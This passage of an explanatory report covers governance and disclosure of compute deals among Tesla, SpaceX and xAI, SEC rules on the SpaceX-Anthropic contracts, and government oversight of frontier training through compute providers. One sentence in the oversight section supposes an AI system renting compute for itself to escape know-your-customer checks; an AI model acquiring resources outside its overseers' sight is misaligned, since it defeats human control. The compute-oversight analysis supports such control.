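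The law also limits who can bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. A listed company can set a minimum combined shareholding for the plaintiffs, as high as 3% of its shares. Tesla adopted a 3% minimum within days.

A 3% stake in Tesla is about 113 million shares. According to Tesla, outside shareholders' holdings were worth $893 billion in mid-2025, so a 3% stake in the company would have cost well over $25 billion. Richard Tornetta, who brought the Delaware case against Musk's pay, owned nine shares. Besides Musk, Tesla listed only Vanguard and BlackRock as holding 5% or more at the end of 2025, and large index managers rarely sue the companies they invest in.

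Even a shareholder large enough to sue might choose not to. Someone with 3% of the lender in the GPU example would bear about $3 million of the $105 million annual loss, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that and take years. Small shareholders can bring such cases because their lawyers work for a share of the recovery, so a threshold that excludes them removes most of the people who would sue.

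Supporters of the threshold see this as a merit because, they argue, lawyers recruit shareholders with tiny holdings to bring weak cases, and the company pays to defend itself or settle. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) disagrees, calling Texas "jury-rigged to kill shareholder suits in the cradle". A high threshold reduces weak claims but blocks strong ones just as effectively, because it depends on the plaintiff's wealth rather than the evidence.

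The threshold does not apply when shareholders bring direct claims for harm to themselves, including some claims about a merger, or sue under federal securities law. A challenge to a cheap loan of GPUs would almost certainly be derivative, because the loan harms the company first.

Texas also lets a board ask a court to confirm that the members of a committee are independent before they review a deal with an insider. Tesla and SpaceX could use this procedure for the committees considering their merger.

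### Business opportunities and the lawsuit over xAI

The duty of loyalty also bars directors and officers from taking business opportunities that belong to their company. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made sweets and ran soda fountains. He bought into the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money, factory and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

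When an insider takes a business opportunity, Delaware courts consider whether the company could have afforded it, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it put the insider in conflict with the company. An insider is safer if the board hears about the opportunity first and turns it down.

Tesla shareholders made this kind of claim about Musk's 2023 founding of xAI. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla’s Texas Forum Bylaw* (2026) describes claims that Musk took opportunities from Tesla and misused its assets, and that the directors failed to supervise him. The plaintiffs could cite the H100s that Musk redirected to X and the engineers who left Tesla for xAI. In January 2024 Musk also wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, which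 suggests he thought Tesla could have built them.

Tesla worked in AI, but it is less clear that a chatbot was within its line of business, or that its other shareholders would have wanted to pay for one. The AI business that includes xAI and X had an average operating loss of $1.6 billion a quarter in 2025, while Tesla (2026) reported net income of $477 million for the first quarter of 2026. But investors valued xAI's parent at about $230 billion in January 2026, so an order like the one in *Guth*, covering Musk's xAI shares, would have been worth far more to Tesla than the losses.

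No court has decided these questions. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware between 24 May and 13 June 2024, the last on the day Tesla became a Texas company. The suits also covered Musk's purchase of Twitter and alleged insider trading. Two pension funds led the consolidated case, one for public employees in Rhode Island and one for Cleveland bakers and teamsters.

Musk's lawyers accused the court's chief judge of bias, and she reassigned the litigation by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). Judge Bonnie David dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), she enforced a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas, although Tesla adopted it after the plaintiffs had filed. Tesla's shareholders had voted for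 the company's move to Texas, and the plaintiffs did not claim that shareholders had been misled about the bylaw's effect.

In the latest reported step, the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May to revive the cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If the appeal fails and the funds start again in Texas, they will probably face the 3% threshold unless Tesla waives it. Texas also normally allows four years for claims of this kind, so the earliest claims about xAI could expire in March 2027 unless a court excludes the time the case spent in Delaware.

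Musk's legal position at Tesla also remains unsettled. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored his 2018 pay award. But the court did not decide whether he was a controlling shareholder or whether the directors had breached their duties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package*.

### Nasdaq's rule and Tesla's audit committee

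Because lawsuits are harder to bring, review before a deal goes ahead matters more. Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest. The rule does not set a method for finding a fair price or require a shareholder vote.

A company counts as controlled if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for its directors. Under Nasdaq's rules, a controlled company does not need a mostly independent board, or independent committees for pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee and has to review related-party deals. The New York Stock Exchange uses the same 50% test. SpaceX meets that test because Musk holds more than half of its votes, but Tesla does not. SpaceX signed its leases with Valor before its shares were listed, so exchange rules did not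 require a review at the time.

Tesla needs its audit committee's approval for any related-party deal above $120,000. The committee considers whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as an unconnected company would generally get, and how large the related person's interest is. It can ask for more information before deciding. The policy Tesla describes does not require an outside valuation or competing bids, so the quality of the review depends on how closely the committee questions the deal.

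In April 2026 the committee's members were Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Tesla's board considers every director independent except Musk and his brother Kimbal. Before reaching that view, it considered minority investments by several directors, including Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, or by funds connected with them, in companies that were linked to other directors or did business with Tesla. Hartung's son-in-law also has a non-executive job at Tesla. None of this disqualifies anyone under Nasdaq's rules, but plaintiffs would investigate connections like these.

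A committee could check a price by comparing profit margins, as with Tesla's sales of Megapack batteries to SpaceX. In the first quarter of 2026, those sales brought Tesla $87 million in revenue and cost it $65 million. Its gross margin on them was 25%, compared with 40% for its whole energy business. At a 40% margin, the same batteries would have brought in about $20 million more.

This does not prove that SpaceX got a discount. The energy business also sells home batteries and solar equipment, and its margin a year earlier was only 29%. Using that figure would reduce the gap to about $4 million. Large customers also often pay less. The committee could settle the matter by comparing these sales with Megapack orders of similar size from utilities, which outsiders cannot do.

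A dollar threshold works well for battery sales because there is an invoice. When one company gives another its place in Nvidia's delivery queue, or lets it hire away an engineer, someone has to estimate what the favour is worth to tell whether it exceeds $120,000. The people who know about the favour may have little reason to make that estimate.

### The 2025 vote on investing in xAI

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a non-binding shareholder proposal to authorise an investment in xAI. The board made no recommendation. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support.

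The result is poor evidence of what the independent shareholders wanted, because Tesla did not report how Musk voted. His trust held about 413 million shares. If the trust voted in favour, about 646 million other votes supported the investment, well below the number against. If it abstained, 52% of the other votes supported the investment.

The proposal also did not specify an amount or a price. It would not have met Delaware's standard for a protective vote, which requires shareholders to be informed and counts only the votes of those without a conflict. Tesla agreed to its $2 billion investment about two months later.

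### Tax rules for pricing within a group

Tax law has its own arm's-length rule. Under Section 482 of the US tax code, the tax authority can recalculate the profits of businesses under common control if they charge each other different prices than unconnected companies would. Many other countries follow similar guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When a US company supplies compute to its own lab abroad, as Google does for DeepMind in London, the price affects how much profit each country can tax. In the GPU example, the discount would reduce a profitable lender's tax by about $1.8 million a month at a 21% rate, while a borrower with heavy losses might owe no extra tax. The tax authority would have a reason to object if it decided that the same person controlled both companies. Any extra tax would go to the government and would not repay the lender's shareholders for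 the lost rent. Companies often keep studies of comparable prices to defend themselves in a tax audit, and a court or an audit committee could use those studies too.

### Speed and scrutiny

Connected companies have good reasons to trade compute with each other. If the lender's model is two months late and its 10,000 GPUs are idle, renting them to an affiliate at $1.80 per GPU-hour brings in $13.1 million a month, or $10.2 million after running costs. An outside tenant might want a one-year contract and spend weeks on security checks. The affiliate already knows the engineers and the equipment, and it can return the chips when the lender needs them. Both companies' shareholders gain, even though the rent is below the market rate for a longer contract. Requiring a shareholder vote before every such loan would leave more chips idle.

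However, an audit committee could avoid much of the delay by approving a single standing agreement in advance, with a price tied to recent outside contracts, a right to recall the chips at short notice and regular reports on how many the affiliate is using. Managers could then lend chips the same day, so the need for speed is a weak reason to have no independent review.

The argument for strict review is that outsiders can see very little. The discount in the GPU example is about $26 million a quarter, or 0.1% of sales for a company the size of Tesla, which had revenue of $22.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors would not notice it in the accounts, and a shareholder who did would need to own billions of dollars of stock to sue in Texas.

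## What public companies must disclose about compute deals

A listed company must publish some facts about its largest contracts and its dealings with insiders. In the United States, most of these rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards, whose numbers begin with ASC. Companies publish this information in a prospectus before they first sell shares to the public, in annual and quarterly reports afterwards, and in short reports on Form 8-K when something important happens.

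| Rule | Trigger | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation S-K, Item 404 | A deal above $120,000 in which a director, executive, owner of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, or close relative has a material interest | The person's name and interest, and the approximate value of the deal |
| ASC 850 | A material transaction with a related party | The relationship, the transaction, the amounts in each period and any money still owed |
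| Regulation S-K, Item 601(b)(10) | A material contract outside the company's ordinary business, or an ordinary one in certain categories | The contract itself, though the company can black out some terms |
| Form 8-K | Signing, materially changing or ending such a contract early, or taking on a material debt or lease | The date, the parties and the main terms, within four business days |
| ASC 280 | A customer that supplies 10% or more of revenue | The amount and the division that earned it, but not the customer's name |
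| ASC 440, 606 and 842, and Regulation S-K, Item 303 | Firm commitments to buy, sell or lease | Future amounts, often by year |

### Deals with insiders

Item 404's threshold is low enough to cover very small deals. For 2025, Tesla listed about $400,000 for its use of a SpaceX aircraft and about $150,000 in pay for a director's son-in-law. An annual report covers deals since the start of the latest financial year, while a prospectus normally goes back two years further.

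A very large deal can fall outside Item 404 if the other company is not a related person. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, so the size of their stakes alone might not bring their cloud contracts under the rule. Anthropic described those contracts in its prospectus anyway, and investors could hardly have judged the company without that information.

ASC 850 also covers transactions that have no price. If Tesla had let xAI use a large part of its Cortex training cluster for free, Tesla would have had to describe the arrangement in its accounts, provided it was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. A discount of $26 million a quarter, as in the earlier GPU loan example, might not be material to a company with Tesla's sales, but it would still be far above Item 404's threshold.

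Under ASC 850, a company can state in its accounts that a related-party deal was on arm's-length terms only if it can substantiate the claim, for instance with competing bids or recent contracts with outside customers. A company with no comparable prices therefore has a legitimate reason to make no such claim, which may explain why SpaceX's description of its Valor leases doesn't include one.

When related parties merge, their dealings with each other no longer appear in the combined accounts. SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, so anything xAI paid SpaceX in 2025 cancels out. If Tesla and SpaceX merge, Tesla's future battery sales to the AI business will cancel out in the same way.

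### Contracts, customers and future payments

A company does not normally have to file a contract that belongs to its ordinary business. Item 601(b)(10) makes exceptions for four kinds of ordinary contract, unless they are too small to matter:

- a contract with a director, an officer or a shareholder named in the filing
- a contract on which the company's business is "substantially dependent"
- a purchase or sale of property worth more than 15% of the company's fixed assets
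- a material lease

The SEC's examples of contracts on which a company substantially depends include a continuing contract to sell the major part of its products or services. A company that has to file a contract can redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, as CoreWeave did with its Meta and OpenAI agreements. Wanting to keep prices secret is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold a whole contract.

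Form 8-K uses the same test for ordinary business, so a company that decides it does not have to file a contract will usually decide that it does not have to report signing, amending or ending it either. The form has no such exemption for long-term debt and leases. A company that rents out compute may therefore have to report the lease that finances its chips within days, but not the customer contract that is supposed to cover the lease payments.

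Until 2020, the SEC required a company to name any customer that supplied at least 10% of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm it. The SEC now requires a description of any material dependence on certain customers, which leaves more to the company's judgement. The accounting standard ASC 280 still requires a company to disclose the percentage or amount of revenue from each customer that supplies at least 10%. Companies under common control count as one customer, as does the whole federal government.

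Buyers and sellers disclose future payments differently. A developer with a take-or-pay contract has to disclose the payments it cannot avoid and any large leases that have not yet started. A cloud company discloses contracted revenue it has not yet earned, counting only the period in which the customer is bound.

A three-year contract at $1 billion a month has a headline value of $36 billion. If the customer can cancel after three months with 90 days' notice, the seller would count only about $6 billion. Accounting standards let the seller leave out even that $6 billion, because the binding period is less than a year.

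SpaceX's figures fit this pattern. The company reported $14.1 billion of new cloud agreements in its second-quarter results, according to Fortune (2026). Its contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection had a combined headline value of about $81 billion in June, but the binding part of the Anthropic and Google contracts was at most about $13 billion. SpaceX probably counted only binding commitments in the $14.1 billion.

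### SpaceX's answer to the SEC

Before a company lists its shares, SEC staff review its draft prospectus and send written comments. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) describes four rounds of comments for SpaceX. The first letter, on 24 April 2026, contained 56 comments, against an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent listings. The SEC released the letters on 13 July, a month after the shares began trading, so investors in the original sale could not read them before buying.

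SEC staff wrote to SpaceX about the Anthropic contracts on 29 May. They noted that SpaceX had disclosed the $1.25 billion monthly fee after an earlier staff comment, which suggests that investors learned the price partly because the SEC had asked for more detail. The staff then asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement", citing Item 601(b)(10), according to the letter as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

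SpaceX replied through its lawyers on 1 June. Cape Fear Advisors sets out the argument, which has three parts:

1. SpaceX signed the contracts in the ordinary course of business, and they fit none of the four exceptions.
2. If the contracts ended, SpaceX could easily give the capacity to other customers, because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models.
3. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty, which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

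SpaceX added that it had negotiated the exit clause partly to gain this flexibility. Musk had said much the same on X four days earlier. The share sale went ahead on 12 June without the contracts, but that does not mean the SEC endorsed SpaceX's reading of the rule.

The third part of the argument rests on the difference between relying on a contract and relying on a customer. A contract that Anthropic can soon cancel guarantees SpaceX only a few months of income, so SpaceX can say that its business does not depend on the contract's promises. But a supplier can depend heavily on a customer that is free to leave, and that freedom makes the dependence riskier and gives investors more reason to want the exact terms. SpaceX's reading would also let a company avoid filing a contract by adding an exit clause, although SpaceX had a commercial reason to include one, since it might need the chips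 back.

Anthropic's contract was already very large relative to SpaceX's revenue in June. Cape Fear Advisors compares Anthropic's fee of about $15 billion a year with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. If SpaceX's other sales had stayed at that level, Anthropic would have supplied about 45% of revenue, or about a third if Google's $11 billion a year is added to the total. Neither share is "the major part" if that means more than half, which favors SpaceX. But the SEC gives that phrase as an example of dependence, not a minimum.

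### Customer B

SpaceX's later reports give the share of revenue that came from "Customer B" without naming the company.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's revenue | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Customer B's share | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Customer B's payments | About $1.5 billion | About $5.0 billion |
| AI division's revenue | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
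| Customer B's share of the division's revenue | About 58% | About 67% |

In August, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* inferred that the 19.5% figure referred to Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg confirmed this on 29 October through a person familiar with the matter.

SpaceX's own percentages support the identification. Customer B supplied 24.2% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. If it paid nothing before April, SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter, in billions of dollars, was

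$$\frac{1.52 + 5.03}{0.242} - 7.8 - 14.6 \approx 4.7$$

That equals SpaceX's average quarterly revenue in 2025. If Customer B had also paid $1 billion in the first quarter, the same calculation would give $8.8 billion, more than SpaceX earned in the second quarter, when sales were growing fast. So Customer B was almost certainly new in the spring, when Anthropic signed.

Only one other customer supplied more than 10% of third-quarter revenue. It supplied 16.6% and may be several US government agencies combined, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. SpaceX's shares fell 0.9% by the close on the day of Bloomberg's report and another 1.7% in after-hours trading. The name seems to have mattered a little to investors, though other news could have moved the price too.

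### Testing SpaceX's argument against later facts

The claim that renting out compute is ordinary business now has more support. SpaceX signed Google and Reflection as compute customers in June, and the rentals helped its AI division go from a $2.47 billion operating loss in the first quarter to its first profit in the third.

SpaceX's claim that it could find other customers is still untested, because Anthropic has not left. Google's interest in more capacity supports the claim. But SpaceX made it about a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, and would now have to replace about $3.1 billion. Financing for data centres has also become harder to get. Stanciuc quotes Musk as writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. If many neoclouds fail, SpaceX might gain customers who need a new supplier,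 or it might have to compete with cheap chips from bankrupt companies.

The claim about the 90-day exit is now weaker. The clause has not changed, but the October terms moved the first dates for giving notice to early 2027. Because Anthropic cannot withdraw SpaceX's income from the deal for months, SpaceX relies more on the contracts themselves than it did in June.

SpaceX's investors learned the new terms of its contract with Anthropic from Anthropic. In August, SpaceX wrote that its cloud contracts generally allow termination on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". On 22 October, it reported no material change to that warning. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed the higher fee and the later notice dates in its prospectus.

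Anthropic also doesn't give an exact end date, only that the contracts end sometime in 2029, with a maximum of $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that if they still ended in May 2029, as under the June terms, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of that maximum would remain unspent. Either the contracts now run longer or the maximum allows Anthropic to buy more.

In July, Cape Fear Advisors predicted that SpaceX would have to report any material amendment to its compute contracts promptly on Form 8-K. The prediction assumed that an agreement important enough to feature in a share sale would also count as material under Form 8-K. But SpaceX had argued in June that the contracts were ordinary business, and on that basis it kept both the contracts and their later amendments out of its filings. By the end of October, SpaceX had filed ten Form 8-K reports since its prospectus. Only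 the *Form 8-K* (2026) of 16 June, which attached the Cursor merger agreement, reported a new material agreement.

SpaceX had a reasonable case for not filing the contract in June, when it was a month old and either company could have left by early November. The case for filing is stronger now because Anthropic supplies a third of SpaceX's revenue and two-thirds of its AI division's, and is committed for longer. Filing would also reveal terms other than the price, such as when SpaceX can suspend service and what it can learn about Anthropic's use of the chips.

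SpaceX's annual report for 2026 must list its material contracts. The company classifies itself in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) as a non-accelerated filer, a category that includes newly listed companies of any size, so it has 90 days after the end of the year to file, or until the end of March 2027.

If SpaceX is wrong about the rule, the consequences depend on which document omitted the information. People who bought shares under a prospectus can sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required. For later reports, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, so investors have to show that the omission made another statement misleading. That would be hard here, because "a number of months" is true of both the June and the October terms.

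### Two figures for Tesla's sales to xAI

Tesla and SpaceX have published different figures for xAI's purchases from Tesla in 2025. Tesla recorded $430.1 million of revenue from xAI, mostly from Megapack batteries. SpaceX's prospectus reportedly lists $506 million of purchases, about 18% more.

Timing is the most likely explanation. A buyer may count a purchase when it pays or takes delivery, while a seller may have to wait until it has finished the promised work, such as installing and testing the batteries. Tesla recorded another $78.1 million from xAI in January and February 2026, close to the $76 million difference. If xAI had already counted those batteries in 2025, they would account for all of it. The match could be a coincidence, and the same delay at the start of 2025 would have raised Tesla's figure for that year. Timing can explain the whole difference only if the value of purchases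 counted by xAI but not yet by Tesla grew by $76 million over the year.

Sales tax could explain part of the difference. Sellers usually leave it out of revenue, while buyers may include it in the cost. Tennessee and Mississippi, where the Colossus sites are, both have a general rate of 7%, which would add about $30 million if no exemption applied. Payments for long-term maintenance could also explain part of it, because Tesla would spread that revenue over several years.

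The two companies may also have counted different buyers. SpaceX's figure could include purchases by X, or batteries that xAI bought through a contractor and that Tesla recorded as a sale to the contractor. It cannot include all of SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla, because Tesla reports those separately at $143.3 million, and Tesla's two figures add up to $573.4 million, which is more than SpaceX's figure.

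Under any of these explanations, both companies' figures could be correct. Item 404 requires companies to disclose the approximate value of a deal, but it doesn't require them to measure that value by revenue, invoices or cash, or to reconcile their figures with each other. Comparing what xAI owed Tesla, and what it had paid in advance, at the start and end of 2025 would probably show which explanation is right.

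Tesla states that it sold vehicles to SpaceX at rates generally available to unconnected buyers, but it makes no such statement about the batteries it sold to xAI. The omission is weak evidence of a discount. Vehicles have list prices, while the price of a large battery order depends on its size and installation, so Tesla may have found the claim harder to support for batteries.

SpaceX said its dealings with Tesla were "no less favorable" than an outsider would have offered, but this does not fill the gap for Tesla's shareholders. It means that SpaceX did not get a worse deal than it could have got elsewhere, which would still be true if Tesla had sold the batteries too cheaply.

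### What filings leave out

Securities rules are designed to help investors judge a company's finances, and they contain no specific requirement to disclose:

- which models a developer trained on its own or rented chips
- how much compute each training run used
- how the chips' time was divided between training and inference
- how busy the chips were
- how many chips of each type a customer rented, and at which site

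A company may still have to publish one of these facts if its other statements would mislead investors without it. SEC staff can also press companies to disclose measures that managers use to run the business. They repeatedly asked SpaceX why it did not present monthly user numbers and similar figures, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna. SpaceX publishes its total capacity, which Fortune reports was 1.4 gigawatts by the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Neither figure shows how much of the capacity was in use.

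Customer B's payments show how little revenue reveals about training. Anthropic's June contract works out at about $5.27 per GPU-hour, and the third quarter had 2,208 hours. At that price, $5.03 billion would rent an average of

$$\frac{5.03 \times 10^{9}}{5.27 \times 2{,}208} \approx 432{,}000 \text{ GPUs}$$

If these were all H100s and were used for a single training run all quarter at 40% of peak speed, they would complete about $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, nearly three times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. If Anthropic used them only to answer users' requests, they would do no training. SpaceX would report the same revenue in both cases, and even if every chip sat idle, because the monthly fee is flat.

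Anthropic's accounts show its total spending on compute and infrastructure, but not how much went to each model. The published CoreWeave agreements do not show such a split, and the full text of Anthropic's contract probably would not either.

### What private developers disclose

A private company in the United States does not have to publish annual accounts. It generally has to report to the SEC only once it sells shares to the public, lists them on an exchange, or has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 registered holders of one class of shares. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly do not count towards the 2,000, so a very large developer can stay private for years.

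A private developer chooses what to announce. When Anthropic was private, its announcement of the SpaceX deal gave the number of GPUs and the site's power but, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, no price, length or exit terms. Those became public two weeks later because SpaceX was preparing to list its shares. By October, Anthropic's prospectus contained more about the contracts than SpaceX's quarterly report did.

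Much of the reliable information about OpenAI's compute similarly comes from publicly traded suppliers. Microsoft reports its revenue from OpenAI, and CoreWeave has filed the text of its agreement with OpenAI. These sources show what OpenAI paid or promised particular suppliers, but not its total compute or how it divided that compute between training and inference.

A developer can avoid US disclosure rules if neither it nor its computing supplier is a listed company. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, for example, did not have to report their shared cluster to the SEC. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, but Alphabet's accounts leave out dealings between its own businesses. Investors can see Alphabet's total spending on equipment, but the company does not have to publish how many chips it gave DeepMind or what it would have charged a customer for them.

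## What rented and shared compute means for government oversight

Investor disclosures cover what a developer pays for compute but not what it trains, so a government that wants to know who is training frontier models needs other sources. It can ask the developers, but they may have reasons to delay or omit bad news. It can also ask the companies that supply the compute, though how much those companies know depends on how the developer got its chips.

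### Why governments look to compute

Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it onto a few hard drives, and training methods spread through papers and staff who change jobs. Compute is much harder to hide or move, because a frontier training cluster can fill several buildings. Heim and colleagues point out that officials can detect and count this hardware and deny particular people access to it. Only a handful of companies make the chips, and far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than operate a bank.

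The amount of computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. More compute typically produces a more capable model, according to Egan and Heim (2023) in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, but a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which developers to examine closely than for judging their models.

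### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments oversee AI developers through compute providers, meaning any company that supplies computing power for AI. A provider would secure its buildings, hardware and network against model theft. It would record who its customers are and how much compute they use, and verify what they tell it, for example that they are training several small models rather than one large one. It would also help enforce the rules, perhaps by refusing a large block of chips to a developer that could not prove it had notified the government of a training run.

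Governments already use other businesses in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and banks verify customers' identities, keep records and question suspicious payments.

Egan and Heim propose adapting banks' know-your-customer rules, which require a supplier to check and record who its customers are, for companies that provide computing power. The US government would set a threshold in total computing operations. Providers would identify every customer above it, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile to the Department of Commerce, which could order a provider to deny them access. Every large customer would have to be a real legal entity, which they note would also help stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

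They prefer this to relying on export controls alone. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot recall it or control its use. A cloud provider can cut off a rental at any time, and it knows how much compute the customer has used.

### What a provider can see without reading a customer's data

The simplest evidence is the bill. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and an H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16 bits. To reach $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold in several laws, a customer therefore needs at least

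$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 28 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, the training run needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $208 million at $3 an hour. A provider can safely rule out any customer that has rented much less than the minimum number of chip-hours, although that minimum halves if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers.

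The bill is less useful for the largest customers. Under its June contract with SpaceX, Anthropic rented about 325,000 GPUs, enough to use 28 million chip-hours in less than four days. Anthropic would pass that mark whether it was training a model or answering users' questions, so the provider also has to distinguish training from inference.

Heim and colleagues think cloud providers can probably distinguish training from inference for large workloads, using information they mostly already have. Training produces heavy, steady traffic between thousands of chips for weeks, while inference rises and falls with the number of users. The distinction is less clear in later stages of training, when a model may generate millions of practice answers before each update, a process that looks much like inference.

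Without access to code or data, a provider cannot tell what kind of data a customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. It can close a customer's account but cannot block a particular model. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the work, could eventually fill some of these gaps.

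Contracts can limit oversight further, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does for OpenAI's data. A legal duty to report could override such terms, but a voluntary scheme would have to work around them.

### Who could report a training run

A cloud company is best placed to report on a developer's computing use, because it is a separate business from the developer and has a contract, bills and usage records. But when Microsoft rents a site from Nebius and serves its own customers there, Nebius may know only that its tenant is Microsoft. A know-your-customer rule therefore has to identify the company that runs the work, even when that company rents through an intermediary.

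A cloud company that owns shares in the developer has the same records as one that doesn't, but less reason to use them against its customer. If Amazon reported a serious breach by Anthropic or suspended its service, it would risk losing rental income and lowering the value of its 14.6% stake. Automatic reports in a fixed format would help because Amazon would not have to decide whether to report a company it partly owns.

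A provider that competes with its customer may take too much interest in the customer's work. If a law required SpaceX to classify Anthropic's workloads, SpaceX would learn when Anthropic had started a large training run and could guess when the next Claude model was due. SpaceX might also be quick to report a minor breach or to cut off service while officials investigated. A government could reduce the problem by having providers send it raw usage figures, classifying the workloads itself, and banning any commercial use of the records.

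When a company supplies computing power to an affiliate, there may be no separate customer to check. Google does not need to verify the identity of Google DeepMind, for example, and the same management would be responsible for both the training run and the report about it. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their own use, but someone outside the group would still have to check those records. Power use and chipmakers' records could provide evidence. Nvidia's emails, for example, revealed the swap of H100s between Tesla and X.

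A financing company knows how many chips it bought, what type they are and whether the rent arrives on time. That is enough to calculate the maximum computation the chips could have performed, but not enough to report a training run.

### Why the duty falls on the developer

Take a developer that trains on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. By the usual formula for the size of a run, it reaches $10^{26}$ operations after

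$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

A provider that hosts all the chips can see the full $10^{26}$ operations in its records, but if two providers each host half, each sees only $5 \times 10^{25}$ and has no reason to think its customer has passed the threshold.

A developer may use several suppliers without trying to hide anything. Anthropic does so because no single company could supply enough computing power. Splitting one synchronised training run between distant sites is still slow and expensive, but a developer can easily do the main training with one supplier and the later fine-tuning with another.

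Only the developer knows how much computing power all its suppliers contributed to a given model, so most AI laws make the developer calculate the total. Regulators can then check that figure against providers' records, much as a tax office compares a person's return with reports from banks and employers.

A government agency could also add up each customer's computing use across providers. Each provider would report customers above a lower threshold, such as $10^{25}$ operations, and the agency would combine the reports for each customer and its affiliates. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports so that officials can combine them across providers. The agency would need to know who owns each customer, and it would receive reports about many companies that never train a frontier model. California, New York and the EU have not set up such a count.

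### The US reporting order and the proposed customer rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, briefly required reports from both AI developers and anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. Developers had to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These reports included training plans, security measures and safety-test results. Those who acquired a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was a peak of $10^{20}$ operations per second in one data centre, which is the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in the example.

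Officials could have compared the reported clusters with the reported training runs and asked about any large cluster that matched no run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal requirement to report clusters and training runs.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so providers would not have had to report on OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to American customers using compute at frontier scale.

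The proposal also rested on an executive order from Trump's first term, so the 2025 revocation did not by itself end it. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much weaker. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such a bill would have little point if cloud companies already had a general duty to report.

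Other federal bills put the duty on developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements varying by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An audit could compare a developer's own count of its compute with its suppliers' invoices, a check that most current laws lack. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

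### Export controls on rented chips

For years, US export controls covered selling an advanced chip to a Chinese company but not renting the company the same chip through the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not apply to cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

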